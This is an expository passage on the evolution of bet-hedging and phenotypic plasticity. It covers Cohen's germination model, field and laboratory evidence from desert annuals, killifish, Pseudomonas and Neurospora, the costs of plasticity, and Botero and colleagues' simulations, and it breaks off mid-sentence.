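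According to the formula, the best fraction rises with the yield and approaches p, the frequency of good years. If each successful plant yielded only 2 seeds, just a third of the seeds should germinate, because germinating in a good year would offer little more than staying dormant. If pY is less than s, no seeds should germinate, although the seed bank then slowly dies out.

### Matching the odds

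Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues place Cohen's result in a more general setting. Let pₖ be the probability of environment k, gₓ the fraction of a genotype's offspring with phenotype x, and fₓₖ the fitness of that phenotype in that environment. The genotype's long-run growth rate is

r = Σₖ pₖ ln(Σₓ gₓ fₓₖ).

The inner sum is the genotype's average fitness in one environment, and the outer sum averages its logarithm over all the environments.

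The simplest case is one in which each phenotype survives in only one environment. If dₖ is the fitness of the specialist on environment k, the growth rate becomes

r = Σₖ pₖ ln gₖ + Σₖ pₖ ln dₖ.

The second sum does not depend on the mixture. The first is highest when gₖ = pₖ for every environment, so the best genotype produces each specialist as often as its environment occurs. If 30 per cent of years are dry, 30 per cent of the offspring should be dry-year specialists, even if a wet-year specialist leaves ten times as many young in a wet year as a dry-year specialist does in a dry one.

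Most phenotypes survive in more than one environment. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues deal with this by treating each phenotype as a blend of two imaginary types that are completely specialised. In Cohen's model, a germinating seed is completely specialised on good years. A dormant seed is a little useful in good years too, and in the example above it counts as 8 per cent invested in good years and 92 per cent in bad ones. With 56.5 per cent of seeds germinating and 43.5 per cent dormant, the genotype's total investment in good years is

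0.565 + 0.435 × 0.08 = 0.60,

which is exactly the frequency of good years. The best germination fraction is below 0.60 only because the dormant seeds make up the difference.

The same approach gives the cost of a poor match. If sₖ is the genotype's investment in environment k, its growth rate falls short of the best possible by

Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/sₖ).

Information theorists call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. In the example, a plant that germinates 90 per cent of its seeds has an investment of 0.908 in good years and a divergence of 0.34, so its population's yearly growth factor is only e^(−0.34), or 71 per cent, of the best possible. A plant that germinates 50 per cent has a divergence of 0.007, and its growth factor is less than 1 per cent below the best. Selection therefore acts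 strongly against a large mismatch but only weakly near the optimum.

### When one type of tadpole is enough

Hedging is only sometimes better than a single compromise. In Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues' model of frogs in temporary ponds, the trade-off between wet and dry years is weak for tadpoles that metamorphose between days 32 and 34, but strong for those that do so between days 34 and 48. If the best single phenotype falls in the later period, a genotype can do better by producing some tadpoles that leave the water on day 34 and others that leave on day 48.

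A 48-day tadpole has a fitness of 2.42 in wet years and zero in dry ones, so it is completely specialised on wet years. No tadpole is completely specialised on dry years, because every tadpole does better in wet ones. The 34-day tadpole is only 38 per cent invested in dry years and 62 per cent in wet ones.

The best mixture matches investment to the frequency of dry years, so the proportion of 34-day tadpoles should be that frequency divided by 0.38. When 10 per cent of years are dry, about a quarter of the tadpoles should leave at 34 days. The proportion rises to half at 19 per cent and to all of them at 38 per cent. When more than 38 per cent of years are dry, mixing is no longer best, because no mixture of the two types invests enough in dry years. The best genotype then produces a single type that leaves between days 32 and 34.

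This calculation assumes that being able to produce two types does not itself reduce fitness. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues also consider a case where it reduces the fitness of every mixed genotype by the same proportion. In their example, mixing is then better only when fewer than 25 per cent of years are dry. A small reduction is enough to have this effect, because when 25 per cent of years are dry, a genotype that produces only 34-day tadpoles grows less than 4 per cent more slowly per generation than the best mixture would without the reduction. In 2008 Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues knew of no study that had measured such a reduction in an organism that varies its offspring at random.

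Differences between ponds within the same year can remove the benefit of spreading bets. When ponds vary more in how long they hold water, some dry up early in wet years and some last in dry years. A late tadpole then has some chance of surviving a dry year, and types that metamorphose on similar dates become more alike in average fitness. With enough variation between ponds, the trade-off is weak throughout and a single type is best, however often droughts occur.

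### Small populations

These results assume a population large enough that extinction is not a concern. Mendívil-Carboni, Mazo and Dinis (2026), in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments*, simulated populations at risk of extinction. The environment switched at random between favourable and harsh periods of equal average length. One phenotype reproduced quickly in favourable periods (rate 1.0) and died quickly in harsh ones (also 1.0). The other reproduced slowly (0.2) but rarely died (0.1). Each individual inherited a probability of producing the fast-reproducing phenotype, and mutations occasionally changed that probability.

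With the population capped at 100, average growth was highest when about 80 per cent of offspring were of the fast type, but the risk of extinction was lowest when almost none were. Populations evolved an intermediate mixture, which grew more slowly than the 80 per cent mixture but was less likely to go extinct. As Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues raised the cap, the evolved mixture moved towards the one that maximised growth. The mutation rate had much less effect.

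The safer mixtures prevailed partly because populations with riskier ones died out sooner. Mendívil-Carboni and colleagues restarted the simulation after each extinction and averaged over all the runs, so strategies that kept a population alive contributed to the average for longer. In nature, this would correspond to a species with many small, isolated populations that sometimes die out and are replaced. A single small population isn't replaced in this way, and competition within it still favours growth.

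### What would count as evidence

Many organisms produce variable offspring, but variation can have other causes. It may reflect genetic differences, responses to cues that researchers have missed, or simply imprecise development. In 2011 the biologist A. M. Simons proposed six grades of evidence for bet-hedging, which *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* lists in order of increasing strength:

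1. a description of a trait that might be a hedge;
2. measurements showing that the relevant part of the environment varies;
3. evidence that genotypes differ in how variable they are, or a genetic mechanism behind the variability;
4. evidence that the different phenotypes differ in fitness;
5. experiments showing that hedging raises geometric mean fitness in a fluctuating environment;
6. a match between the observed amount of variation and the amount that theory predicts.

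Strong evidence of hedging is rare because the benefit appears only over many generations, including bad ones. In a yeast experiment by Raghu, Smith and Simons, described in *Data from: Avoiding dead ends* (2025), one treatment applied a heat shock only about once every 50 generations. An annual plant has one generation a year, so a botanist might wait 50 years for a comparable event. An exact match with theory is also hard to show, because selection near the optimum is so weak that real populations could easily drift from the predicted value.

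In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found striking differences between individual fruit flies in the light and temperature they prefer. They used weather records to model how flies with different temperature preferences would survive and reproduce, and concluded that the variation may be a hedge. The later *Drosophila* study that lists Simons' grades compared flies from Finland with flies from Kenya, where light and temperature fluctuate less. Strains from the two places differ in how variable their light preferences are, even when they live in the laboratory, which supports a genetic basis for the variability. This does not show that a fly's preference affects its fitness, and without such an effect the variation would not be a hedge.

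### Desert seeds and killifish eggs

The best-known field case is the annual plants of the Sonoran Desert, where rainfall largely determines whether a plant reproduces. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes delayed germination as the classic example of bet-hedging and as clearly demonstrated in these plants. The benefit of delaying germination depends partly on how many seeds die in the soil, as in Cohen's model.

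Some evidence comes from comparisons between species, notably D. L. Venable's 2007 study of desert annuals. These comparisons have found that species in places with unpredictable rain produce seeds with highly variable germination times, as theory predicts. They are weaker evidence of exactly how much each species hedges, because its best germination fraction also depends on its yield in good years and on how well its seeds survive.

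Comparing populations within a species avoids some of these complications. Clauss and Venable (2000), in *Seed Germination in Desert Annuals*, studied several populations of the desert annual *Plantago insularis* along a rainfall gradient. Researchers still have to separate bet hedging from the seeds' plastic response to rain.

Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024), in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, agree that ecological studies support selection for variable germination times. They also show how the variation in *Arabidopsis*, a small plant common in genetics research, could protect a lineage against unpredictable lethal stress. But biologists still know relatively little about how genetically identical seeds from the same batch come to differ.

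Annual killifish face much the same problem as desert annuals. They live in pools that dry up each year, and their eggs survive in the soil until the rains return. If an egg hatches after a brief shower, the pool may dry again before the fish can breed. Hedging theory therefore suggests that species from places with less predictable rain should have eggs that vary more in when they develop.

In *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, Rowiński, Sowersby and colleagues (2021) tested this prediction in seven species. They raised eggs at 21, 23 and 25 °C and checked them weekly for pigmented eyes, which appear after the main dormant stage. Of 2,567 eggs, 614 survived long enough to develop them. They then compared how much development time varied within each species with how much rainfall varied early in the rainy season where it lives, using records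 averaging about 50 years.

Species differed substantially in how much development time varied among their eggs, and about 70 per cent of the variation in development time was within species. But this variability had no clear relationship with variation in rainfall. The estimated slope was 0.077, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.56 to 1.13. A slope of 1 would mean that a species with 10 percentage points more relative variation in rainfall also had 10 points more in development time. The interval includes both 1 and moderately negative slopes, so although the study did not find hedging, it is not strong evidence against it.

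The sample was also uneven, with relative variation in rainfall between 27 and 78 per cent for six of the species and 258 per cent for the seventh. Rowiński and colleagues kept the eggs in liquid instead of soil, which may have changed how quickly they developed. They also measured only the time to one stage of development, whereas killifish might hedge by varying whether an egg becomes dormant at all. An earlier study of two related species found no difference between populations in development time but found more fast-developing embryos in drier regions.

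### Hedging in the laboratory

Microbes let researchers control how often conditions change and follow the consequences for many generations. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) watched random switching evolve in the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. They grew 12 lines for 16 rounds, alternating between still and shaken containers. In each round they waited for a type whose colonies looked different from those of its immediate ancestor, then started the next round with cells from a single new colony and discarded the common type, however well it had grown.

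In most lines, each round produced a new mutant that replaced the previous one. In two of the 12 lines, a genotype evolved that switched randomly between producing cells with and without an outer capsule, so it formed two kinds of colony without a new mutation. Both switching genotypes lasted for the remaining seven rounds. Switching did not evolve in any of the control lines, where the researchers always kept the ancestral colony type.

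Beaumont and colleagues then repeated the procedure with one of the switching genotypes but no longer counted its own alternative colonies as new. New mutants drove it to extinction every time, so its earlier persistence depended on switching rather than faster growth. This is direct evidence that hedging can succeed in a fluctuating environment.

The genotype had acquired nine mutations, and the last one caused the switching. When the researchers inserted that mutation into the immediate ancestor, it produced switching and improved growth in still containers. In the original ancestor, it produced switching without the growth advantage. When they reran one round of evolution, switching appeared in 3 of 36 replicates that began with the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 that began with the original. The hedge therefore initially spread because of a growth advantage that depended on earlier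 mutations.

The experimental rules were also unusually favourable to switching. Rejecting the common type favoured new types in every round, and restarting from a single colony removed the switchers' competitors. Without that restart, faster-growing bacteria that did not switch would have eliminated the switchers, which sometimes produced the wrong type. Beaumont and colleagues compare their rule to an animal's immune system, which attacks the forms of a microbe that it already recognises. The experiment is a better guide to such infections than to desert plants, whose seedlings compete with many others.

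Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) tested Cohen's model more directly in *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty*. They exposed the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, whose spores can germinate or stay dormant, to five regimes that differed in how often unpredictable bad "years" occurred. If selection maximised arithmetic mean fitness, dormancy should have disappeared in every regime where the probability of a bad year was below one half. If it maximised geometric mean fitness, dormancy should have risen in proportion to how often bad years occurred.

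The second prediction held. Across 88 independently evolving samples from 12 genetic lineages, the final proportion of dormant spores was proportional to the frequency of bad years. Dormancy rose where it had started too low and fell where it had started too high, so it is unlikely that laboratory conditions simply favoured more or less of it. This match between the amount of hedging and the frequency of bad years is much stronger evidence than the appearance of hedging alone. The experiment shows that selection can adjust dormancy to risk. It doesn't show that wild *Neurospora* has faced enough unpredictable bad years to evolve hedging, because the researchers set the frequency of bad years.

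## Why is not every organism fully flexible?

A plastic genotype with a reliable cue could avoid the poorly suited offspring that diversified bet-hedging produces. In an example by Thomas DeWitt and Brian Langerhans, a perfectly plastic type multiplies tenfold in each of four generations of changing conditions and leaves 10,000 descendants, while a bet-hedger averages just under fivefold and leaves 600.

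De Lisle and Rowe (2023), in *Condition dependence and the paradox of missing plasticity costs*, cite a review of plant transplant experiments in which about half of the traits showed no significant plasticity, even though the advantage of plasticity should have led perfectly plastic organisms to replace all others. Biologists have long suspected that plasticity also has disadvantages, but they have had trouble finding them.

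### Reaction norms

A genotype's reaction norm is its phenotype plotted against the environment. In the simplest case it is a straight line,

z = a + bE,

where z is the phenotype, E is the state of the environment, such as temperature, and b is the genotype's plasticity. A fixed phenotype has a flat line (b = 0), and a more plastic genotype has a steeper one. Real reaction norms may also curve or jump. Some water fleas (*Daphnia*), for example, grow a long spine on the head only if they detect chemicals from predators.

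A large change in phenotype between environments is not necessarily useful. A plant in poor soil, for example, grows smaller mostly because it is short of nutrients.

Developmental plasticity sets the phenotype once, as the organism grows. In some dung beetles, how well a male eats as a larva determines whether he grows horns, and he cannot gain or lose them as an adult. Reversible plasticity lets the phenotype keep changing throughout life. Many ectotherms, for example, tolerate more heat after a few warm days and lose the extra tolerance when the weather cools. Botero (2015) treats the two as separate strategies, each favoured by a different combination of the timescale and predictability of environmental variation.

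### Costs and limits

*Costs and limits of phenotypic plasticity* (DeWitt, Sih and Wilson, 1998) divides the possible constraints on plasticity into costs and limits. A cost makes a plastic genotype less fit than a fixed one even when both produce the same phenotype, while a limit prevents the plastic genotype from producing the best phenotype.

"Costs and limits of phenotypic plasticity" (DeWitt, Sih and Wilson, 1998) lists five costs of flexibility, including maintenance and production. Maintenance costs are the resources an organism uses to keep up its machinery for sensing and responding, whether or not it ever responds. A water flea in a pond without predators, for example, still has to maintain its receptors for predators' chemicals. Production costs arise only when the organism responds. They are the extra resources it uses to produce a phenotype, compared with an organism whose genotype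 always produces that phenotype. An animal that rebuilds its gut for a new diet, for instance, has used resources to build both the old tissue and the new.

Gathering information takes time and energy, and it can be dangerous when an animal has to approach a predator to identify it. Plastic genotypes can also suffer from developmental instability, which means they produce the target trait less precisely, so their offspring differ from each other even in the same environment. Finally, the genes behind a plastic response can harm other traits, or sit close to harmful genes on the chromosome and tend to be inherited with them.

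Unreliable cues are the easiest limit on flexibility to observe. Langerhans and DeWitt (2002) found that snails respond defensively both to sunfish that eat snails and to sunfish that do not. Near the harmless species, the defence burdens the snails without benefiting them. The reliability of cues also affects which strategy evolves.

A response can also come too late, like the defences of the bryozoans described earlier. *High Capacity for Physiological Plasticity Occurs at a Slow Rate in Ectotherms*, a 2025 comparison of species, found that those that can change the most tend to change slowly. A species with a large capacity to adjust may therefore gain little from it in a short heatwave. Theory suggests the opposite pattern, in which animals able to respond quickly should evolve larger responses because the environment changes less while they adjust.

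Plastic genotypes may also be unable to produce phenotypes as extreme as those a fixed genotype can. *Characterization, costs, cues and future perspectives of phenotypic plasticity*, a 2022 review, notes that the range of phenotypes a species covers through plasticity is often smaller than the range that has evolved through divergence.

Animals with a high baseline heat tolerance may also have less room to raise it. Gunderson and Revell (2022) warn that measurement error alone can produce this pattern. If an animal's first reading is too high by chance, its second will probably be closer to the average, and the animal will appear to have acclimated less than it did.

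The last limit applies to features that an organism adds late in development. A snail that thickens its shell after detecting a predator might end up with a weaker shell than one that built a thick shell from the start.

### Paying for the spine or for the ability to grow it

Many apparent costs of plasticity are costs of the phenotype it produces. *Constraints on the evolution of phenotypic plasticity* (Murren, Auld and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with three imaginary genotypes of water flea. One always grows a short spine (200 micrometres), another always grows a long one (800 micrometres), and the third grows a short spine in safe water and a long one near predators. The fitness values below are made up to illustrate the comparison.

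| Genotype | No predators | Predators |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Always long | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Plastic | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In safe water, the long-spined type loses 0.40 by carrying a useless spine. This is a cost of the phenotype, and the same spine becomes an advantage when predators arrive. The plastic type has the right spine in both environments but is always 0.05 behind the fixed type with the same spine. This is the cost of plasticity. If it comes from upkeep, it should appear even where the animal never uses its flexibility.

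A loss of fitness of this size matters only if one environment is rare. Suppose that predators are either present or absent for a whole generation, so that the type with the higher geometric mean fitness wins. The plastic type's mean is 0.95, and the short-spined type's is 0.60^p, where p is the fraction of generations with predators. The short-spined type therefore wins only if predators appear in fewer than about 10 per cent of generations. If plasticity reduced fitness by only 1 per cent, the threshold would be about 2 per cent.

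Experiments on single organisms often cannot separate the disadvantage of having a trait from the disadvantage of being able to switch it on. *Plants respond to herbivory through sequential induction of cheaper defenses* (2025) estimated how much defences reduce growth in common ragweed by comparing plants that already had different levels of them. This comparison gives little information about any growth lost through being able to switch the defences on.

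In *Energy availability influences the dynamics of thermal phenotypic plasticity*, Graham, Burton and Einum (2026) tested whether small crustaceans called amphipods need food to acclimate to heat. They moved the animals from 10 to 20 °C for up to four days, fed half of the groups, and then timed how long the 253 animals kept moving at 30 °C. They estimated that full acclimation would add about 172 minutes to this time for fed animals and 109 for unfed ones. They found strong evidence that food mattered, but could not clearly tell whether hunger made the response smaller or slower.

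Acclimating therefore seems to use energy, at least in this species. Earlier experiments gave a similar result in a beetle but not in a water flea. None of this establishes a cost of plasticity in the strict sense, because Graham and colleagues had no amphipods with permanently high heat tolerance to compare with the flexible ones. High tolerance might use just as much energy in an animal that always has it.

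### The standard test

To isolate the cost of plasticity, researchers raise the same set of genotypes in two environments and measure fitness in at least one of them. They then fit a regression across the genotypes:

w = β₀ + β₁z + β₂p

Here w is a genotype's fitness in the chosen environment, z is its trait value there, and p is its plasticity, often measured as the difference between its trait values in the two environments. Including z separates the effect of plasticity from the effect of having the wrong phenotype. If β₂ is negative, more plastic genotypes have lower fitness than less plastic ones with the same phenotype, which suggests a cost of plasticity. If β₂ is positive, the less plastic genotypes have lower fitness, which biologists call a cost of canalisation, meaning a cost of producing much the same phenotype in every environment.

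Two water flea genotypes might both grow 800-micrometre spines near predators, while in safe water the first grows a 700-micrometre spine and the second, more flexible one grows a 200-micrometre spine. If the second genotype leaves fewer offspring near predators, although its spines there are just as long, the difference counts as evidence that flexibility itself reduces the number of offspring.

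DeWitt applied this approach in 1998 to 29 families of the freshwater snail *Physa heterostropha*, which change shape when they detect predators. Families with more plastic shells grew more slowly, but DeWitt attributed this to a genetic association between plastic shells and cautious behaviour that restricts feeding. The slower-growing snails might therefore have survived better, which the growth measurements would not show. DeWitt found no sign that the more plastic families developed less precisely or were less able to produce extreme shells.

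### What the tests have found

Later tests have mostly failed to find clear costs. *Phenotypic Plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana Is Fitness-Neutral, and Costs Are Lacking* (Shamsid-Deen and Whitney, 2026) summarises two of the earlier reviews. In one, by van Kleunen and Fischer, only 27 of 207 analyses of plants (13 per cent) found a cost. In the other, Auld, Agrawal and Relyea (2010) collected 227 pairs of estimates, each covering two environments, and 62 per cent were not significant. Most of the costs they found appeared in only one environment, whereas a cost of upkeep would be expected in both.

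A 2009 meta-analysis by Van Buskirk and Steiner covered 536 estimates of how plasticity relates to fitness, drawn from 27 studies of plants and animals. The estimates were split between negative and positive about as evenly as they would be by chance. Murren and colleagues point out that 262 were negative, 262 were positive and 12 were zero.

However, about 20 per cent of the estimates in each direction were statistically significant, which is more than chance should produce. Some of these may reflect real costs of plasticity in some species and of canalisation in others. Murren and colleagues suggest other explanations: researchers may leave out non-significant results, small samples produce false positives, and tests on related traits can count the same effect more than once. Simulations by Auld and colleagues showed that the regression can also give biased answers when a trait's value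 and its plasticity are strongly correlated.

In a 2026 study, Shamsid-Deen and Whitney grew 1,008 plants from 21 strains of *Arabidopsis*, with and without fertiliser, a competing grass and caterpillars. The caterpillars had no detectable effect on the traits, so the analysis used only the other two treatments. Of 32 estimates of the effect of plasticity on seed output, 20 were positive and 12 negative. Only one, a positive estimate, was significant after correction for multiple tests. Strains whose leaf number responded more to fertiliser also produced more seeds without fertiliser.

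This is weak evidence that costs are absent, because each regression had only about 21 data points. One estimate, for plasticity in how long the plants flowered, was fairly large and negative (−0.42 standard deviations of seed output for each standard deviation of plasticity) but not significant. Shamsid-Deen and Whitney measured plasticity by dividing the variation between treatments by the variation within them, so a strain could score highly because its plants were unusually uniform, even if its response was modest.

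Love and Ferris (2026), in *Phenotypic plasticity is broadly adaptive across an elevation gradient*, studied this question in the field. They crossed a monkeyflower whose leaf shape barely responds to day length with one whose leaf shape responds strongly, and inbred the descendants to create 225 lines with different combinations of the parents' genes. After measuring each line's plasticity indoors, they planted 4,950 plants from these lines and their parents in five gardens in Yosemite National Park. They expected selection against plasticity at low elevation.

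The lines that produced the most seeds per plant at both elevations were plastic ones whose leaves become more deeply lobed under short days. At high elevation, the model's estimates imply that those that set seed produced about twice as many seeds as non-plastic lines. Lines with the opposite response, more deeply lobed leaves under long days, also did better than non-plastic lines at high elevation, but not clearly at low elevation. Survival was very poor in the low-elevation gardens, where less than 1 per cent of either parent's plants reached flowering.

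Love and Ferris could not reliably measure leaf shape in the field, so they did not compare plastic and non-plastic plants with the same leaves. Their result shows that plasticity, or something inherited with it, had a net benefit. Plasticity could still have a harmful effect that is smaller than the benefit.

Other field results are mixed. Love and Ferris cite a study of *Brassica rapa* that found significant costs of plasticity for several traits, and a study of rice that found no costs of useful plasticity in how strongly genes are expressed.

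### Why a real cost might not appear

De Lisle and Rowe think the standard test can miss even a large loss of fitness from plasticity, because organisms differ in condition, meaning the total resources available to them. A survey of households would find that larger houses and larger cars go together, because rich households can spend more on both, even though money spent on the car cannot also go on the house. In the same way, a well-fed genotype may produce many offspring despite the resources it uses for plasticity.

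In De Lisle and Rowe's simplest model, plasticity rises in proportion to condition, the resources available to an organism. Suppose that each unit of plasticity lowers fitness by 0.2, but the extra resources that accompany it raise fitness by 0.5 in other ways. A regression of fitness on plasticity gives a coefficient of +0.3, so plasticity appears beneficial. The coefficient is negative only if plasticity lowers fitness by more than the extra resources raise it, which De Lisle and Rowe consider unlikely.

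The second model keeps the fitness cost of the machinery for plasticity but also lets resources affect the trait itself. A genotype that feeds well in one environment grows a larger trait there, so it appears more plastic even though it has no extra machinery. This variation hides the machinery's cost. The cost is easiest to detect when researchers measure fitness in a poor environment and compare the trait with its value in a better one. Reviews have often found higher costs under stress, but under this model the true cost could be the same everywhere and just easier to detect in hard conditions.

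Measuring condition directly would help to test this explanation, but De Lisle and Rowe know of no earlier studies that routinely did so. For now, the explanation shows only that costs could exist even when studies don't detect them.

Selection may also make the disadvantages of plasticity hard to detect. If plasticity reduces fitness much more in some genotypes than in others, the most affected genotypes should disappear from natural populations before anyone can measure them. In *Adaptive Value and Costs of Physiological Plasticity to Soil Moisture Limitation*, Maherali, Caruso and colleagues (2010) describe evidence that crosses between populations can recover these genotypes, and they used such crosses in a wild oat to look for disadvantages of plasticity.

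Costs seem to appear more often in crossed lines than in families taken from nature. But De Lisle and Rowe's explanation predicts the same pattern, because crossing also breaks up inherited associations between plasticity and good condition. The monkeyflower experiment also used crossed lines but found an advantage, so crossing does not reliably reveal a cost.

Selection can also reduce the burden a response places on an organism over time. Murren and colleagues give an example from yeast. An ancestral gene both detected the sugar galactose and helped to digest it, so the cell had to make some of the gene's product even when there was no galactose. The gene later duplicated, and one copy specialised in detection while the other became active mainly when the sugar was present. Plasticity may also have evolved mainly in traits where the burden was small from the start. If so, studies of plastic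 traits would underestimate the burden of flexibility in other traits.

### Losing flexibility without a cost

A plastic response can disappear even if maintaining it doesn't lower fitness. If an environment stops occurring, mutations that damage the response to it no longer reduce fitness, so they accumulate. Selection would also eliminate an unused response if maintaining it lowered fitness, but mutation is the more important cause whenever the rate of damaging mutations per generation exceeds the fraction by which maintenance lowers fitness. For example, mutation would be the main cause of the loss if it disabled the response in one cell in 10,000 per generation and maintenance lowered fitness by one part in 100,000.

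Murren and colleagues describe a test in the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which can form tough, dormant spores when food runs short. Maughan and colleagues grew five populations for 6,000 generations without selection for spore formation. They measured how often mutations destroyed this ability and used that rate to predict how quickly it would disappear if keeping it did not reduce fitness. All five populations lost the ability, but only one lost it faster than predicted in a way that suggested selection. Even in that population, the damaging mutation may have spread because it occurred alongside a beneficial one.

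In the 2022 experiment *Evolution of thermal tolerance and phenotypic plasticity*, plasticity rose to between 1.5 and 2.9 times its ancestral level under rapid temperature fluctuations. When the researchers moved the more plastic samples to stable temperatures, their growth did not fall markedly, so any growth lost to maintaining plasticity was too small to measure.

The same decay can limit plasticity in environments that are merely rare. If water fleas use a gene only near predators, selection acts on it only when predators are present, so harmful mutations in it can persist longer than they would in a specialist that always uses the gene. *Toward a population genetic framework of developmental evolution* (2010) argues that the more alternative phenotypes a genotype maintains, the less well it can keep each one free of harmful mutations. In social insects and beetles, genes specific to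 one of several alternative body forms have diverged faster than other genes, as expected from this argument. However, the argument applies only to genes that an organism uses in some environments but not others, and such genes may be uncommon.

Murren and colleagues conclude that weak selection of this kind probably restrains plasticity more than upkeep does. Direct evidence on upkeep supports them so far. In a comparison of more than 900 *Daphnia* genes, for example, genotypes with broad, plastic tolerance of salt used no more resources to make gene products than genotypes with narrow tolerance. But the long experiments that can separate decay from selection require fast-breeding microbes, which Murren and colleagues acknowledge may be the organisms least likely to lose much fitness by being plastic.

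Animals that learn are a likely exception. Learning requires a brain that takes many resources to grow and run, leaving fewer for reproduction. A young animal also has to try behaviours that fail before it finds ones that work, so at first it performs worse than a specialist that already has the right behaviour. For learning, the cost of plasticity and the cost of the phenotype are hard to separate, because the animal adjusts using its brain, which also accounts for a large part of the resources it spends.

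## How do speed and predictability decide which response wins?

A flexible organism does best when its cues are reliable and it can respond before conditions change again. In *Evolutionary tipping points in the capacity to adapt to environmental change* (2015), Botero, Weissing and colleagues varied the speed and predictability of environmental change separately in one simulation. Plasticity, bet-hedging and adaptive tracking could all evolve, and each won in a different range of conditions. Other models broadly agree on what favours each response, but in several the responses evolve together.

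### Botero and colleagues' model

The simulated animals live for five time steps and do best when their insulation matches the temperature, which follows a regular cycle:

E = sin(2πt / 5R)

Here t is time and R is the number of generations per cycle. Every animal lives through a full cycle if R is 1, but the temperature barely changes during a lifetime if R is 1,000.

Before each step the animals receive a cue, drawn from a normal distribution with mean P × E and standard deviation (1 − P)/3, where E is the temperature. The cue equals the temperature when P is 1 and is pure noise when P is 0. At intermediate values, the correlation between cue and temperature can be much higher than P itself. By this formula, it is about 0.67 when P is 0.3 and about 0.47 when P is 0.2.

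Each animal inherits seven traits. Two set the baseline and slope of a reaction norm for insulation, and two more define an alternative reaction norm. The fifth sets the probability of developing by one norm rather than the other, so a genotype can produce a random mixture. An animal is plastic, meaning it responds to cues, only if its sixth trait is above 0.5. The seventh is the probability that a plastic animal readjusts its insulation at each step after development.

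A plastic animal's lifetime payoff is

W = exp(−0.25M) − 0.02 − 0.01n,

where M is the total mismatch between insulation and temperature over its life and n is the number of readjustments. Animals that ignore cues avoid the last two terms, which are the costs of plasticity. When R is 1, a fixed animal with average insulation has a payoff of 0.46. A plastic animal with perfect cues that readjusts four times has a payoff of 0.94, so good information is worth far more than it costs.

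For each combination of R and P, Botero and colleagues ran 100 populations of 5,000 animals for 50,000 generations. In most cases all 100 populations evolved the same response.

### Which response evolved where

| Generations per cycle | Reliable cues | Unreliable cues |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | Reversible plasticity | One average phenotype |
| About 100 | Developmental plasticity | Random mixture |
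| About 1,000 | Developmental plasticity | Adaptive tracking |

When cues are reliable, readjusting is worthwhile only if the temperature changes a lot within an animal's lifetime. As the temperature cycle lengthens, animals still use cues during development but stop adjusting afterwards. When cues are poorer, they stop adjusting at shorter cycles because more of the adjustments are mistakes.

When cues are unreliable, the outcome depends on whether mutation can keep up with the temperature. In very slow cycles, the population's average insulation follows the temperature with a lag. In faster cycles, the temperature changes before a useful mutation can spread.

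When each animal lives through the whole cycle, a single average phenotype evolves, because average insulation keeps the total mismatch low. If a lifetime covers only part of the cycle, genotypes evolve to produce a mixture of heavily and lightly insulated offspring. At about three generations per cycle, for example, one generation may live mostly in warm conditions and a later one mostly in cold, so a genotype does better by producing both kinds.

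At R = 1, every generation goes through the same full cycle, so average insulation gives the highest arithmetic mean fitness of any fixed phenotype. This average phenotype is a generalist, and it evolves because change is fast and the cues are poor. Botero and colleagues describe it as resembling conservative bet-hedging, but at R = 1 it does not meet Starrfelt and Kokko's definition, which requires a lower arithmetic mean fitness.

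The same regions appeared when Botero and colleagues used curved reaction norms, made reproduction depend on population density or gave rare phenotypes an advantage. Doubling either fitness penalty for plasticity meant that cues had to be more reliable for plasticity to evolve. The map also fits examples such as hummingbirds that enter torpor in response to daily changes, and water fleas that grow lifelong helmets where there are predatory fish. These examples are weak support because Botero and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model.

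### Tipping points

Botero and colleagues then tested what happens when the pattern of change itself shifts. They took populations that had already evolved, altered R or P, and ran them for another 1,000 generations. They let population size vary, and an animal with the maximum payoff left 2.2 offspring on average.

Populations often coped with large shifts if the same type of response still worked, but small shifts that called for a different response often led to extinction. In one example with R = 1, P fell from 0.3 to 0.2, which moved the population from the reversible plasticity region to the bet-hedging region. The plastic animals then left fewer than one offspring each, and the population shrank immediately. Most populations died out before the necessary mutations appeared, but a few acquired them in time and recovered.

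The new environment is dangerous partly because it is harsh for any strategy. An animal with fixed, average insulation leaves about 2.2 × 0.46 = 1.01 offspring when R is 1, so even a well-adapted population barely replaces itself. Botero and colleagues allowed for this by comparing the shifted populations with populations that had evolved in the new conditions from the start. The extra risk of extinction appeared only when populations crossed a boundary between regions, even if they moved to a more predictable environment.

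They attribute this extra risk to the number of genetic changes required. To go from plasticity to bet-hedging, a population must reset the switch and adjust almost every other trait, while producing fewer and fewer mutations as it shrinks. Going from reversible to developmental plasticity is much safer because it requires only simple changes.

Tufto (2015) objects in *Genetic evolution, plasticity and bet-hedging as adaptive responses* that the collapses may easily result from how the model represents genes. A single trait turns plasticity on or off. When plasticity is on, the full fitness penalty for developing it applies, and when it is off, the slope resets to zero. Plasticity switches only when the trait crosses 0.5, and a typical mutation moves the trait by only about 0.05. A population at 0.8 may therefore need several mutations that bring no benefit before one turns plasticity off.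 If many genes each reduced plasticity slightly, selection could favour every step. Botero and colleagues also expect fewer extinctions where simple genetic changes are enough, so how common tipping points are in nature depends largely on the genetics of real traits.

### When random switching beats sensing

Edo Kussell and Stanislas Leibler's 2005 model of microbes seems to contradict Botero and colleagues' model. In the 2005 model, cells can either sense the environment and switch to the best phenotype, or switch at random without a sensor. Random switching wins when the environment changes rarely, whereas in Botero and colleagues' model, slow change with good cues favours plasticity.

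The explanation lies in when each strategy loses growth. A sensor slows growth all the time. Random switchers lose most of theirs just after a change, while the few cells that already have the right phenotype multiply. In the simplest case, two environments alternate and each lasts for an average time T. Well-suited cells grow faster than the others by Δ, and cells with a sensor switch almost instantly. Sensing wins only if it reduces the growth rate by less than

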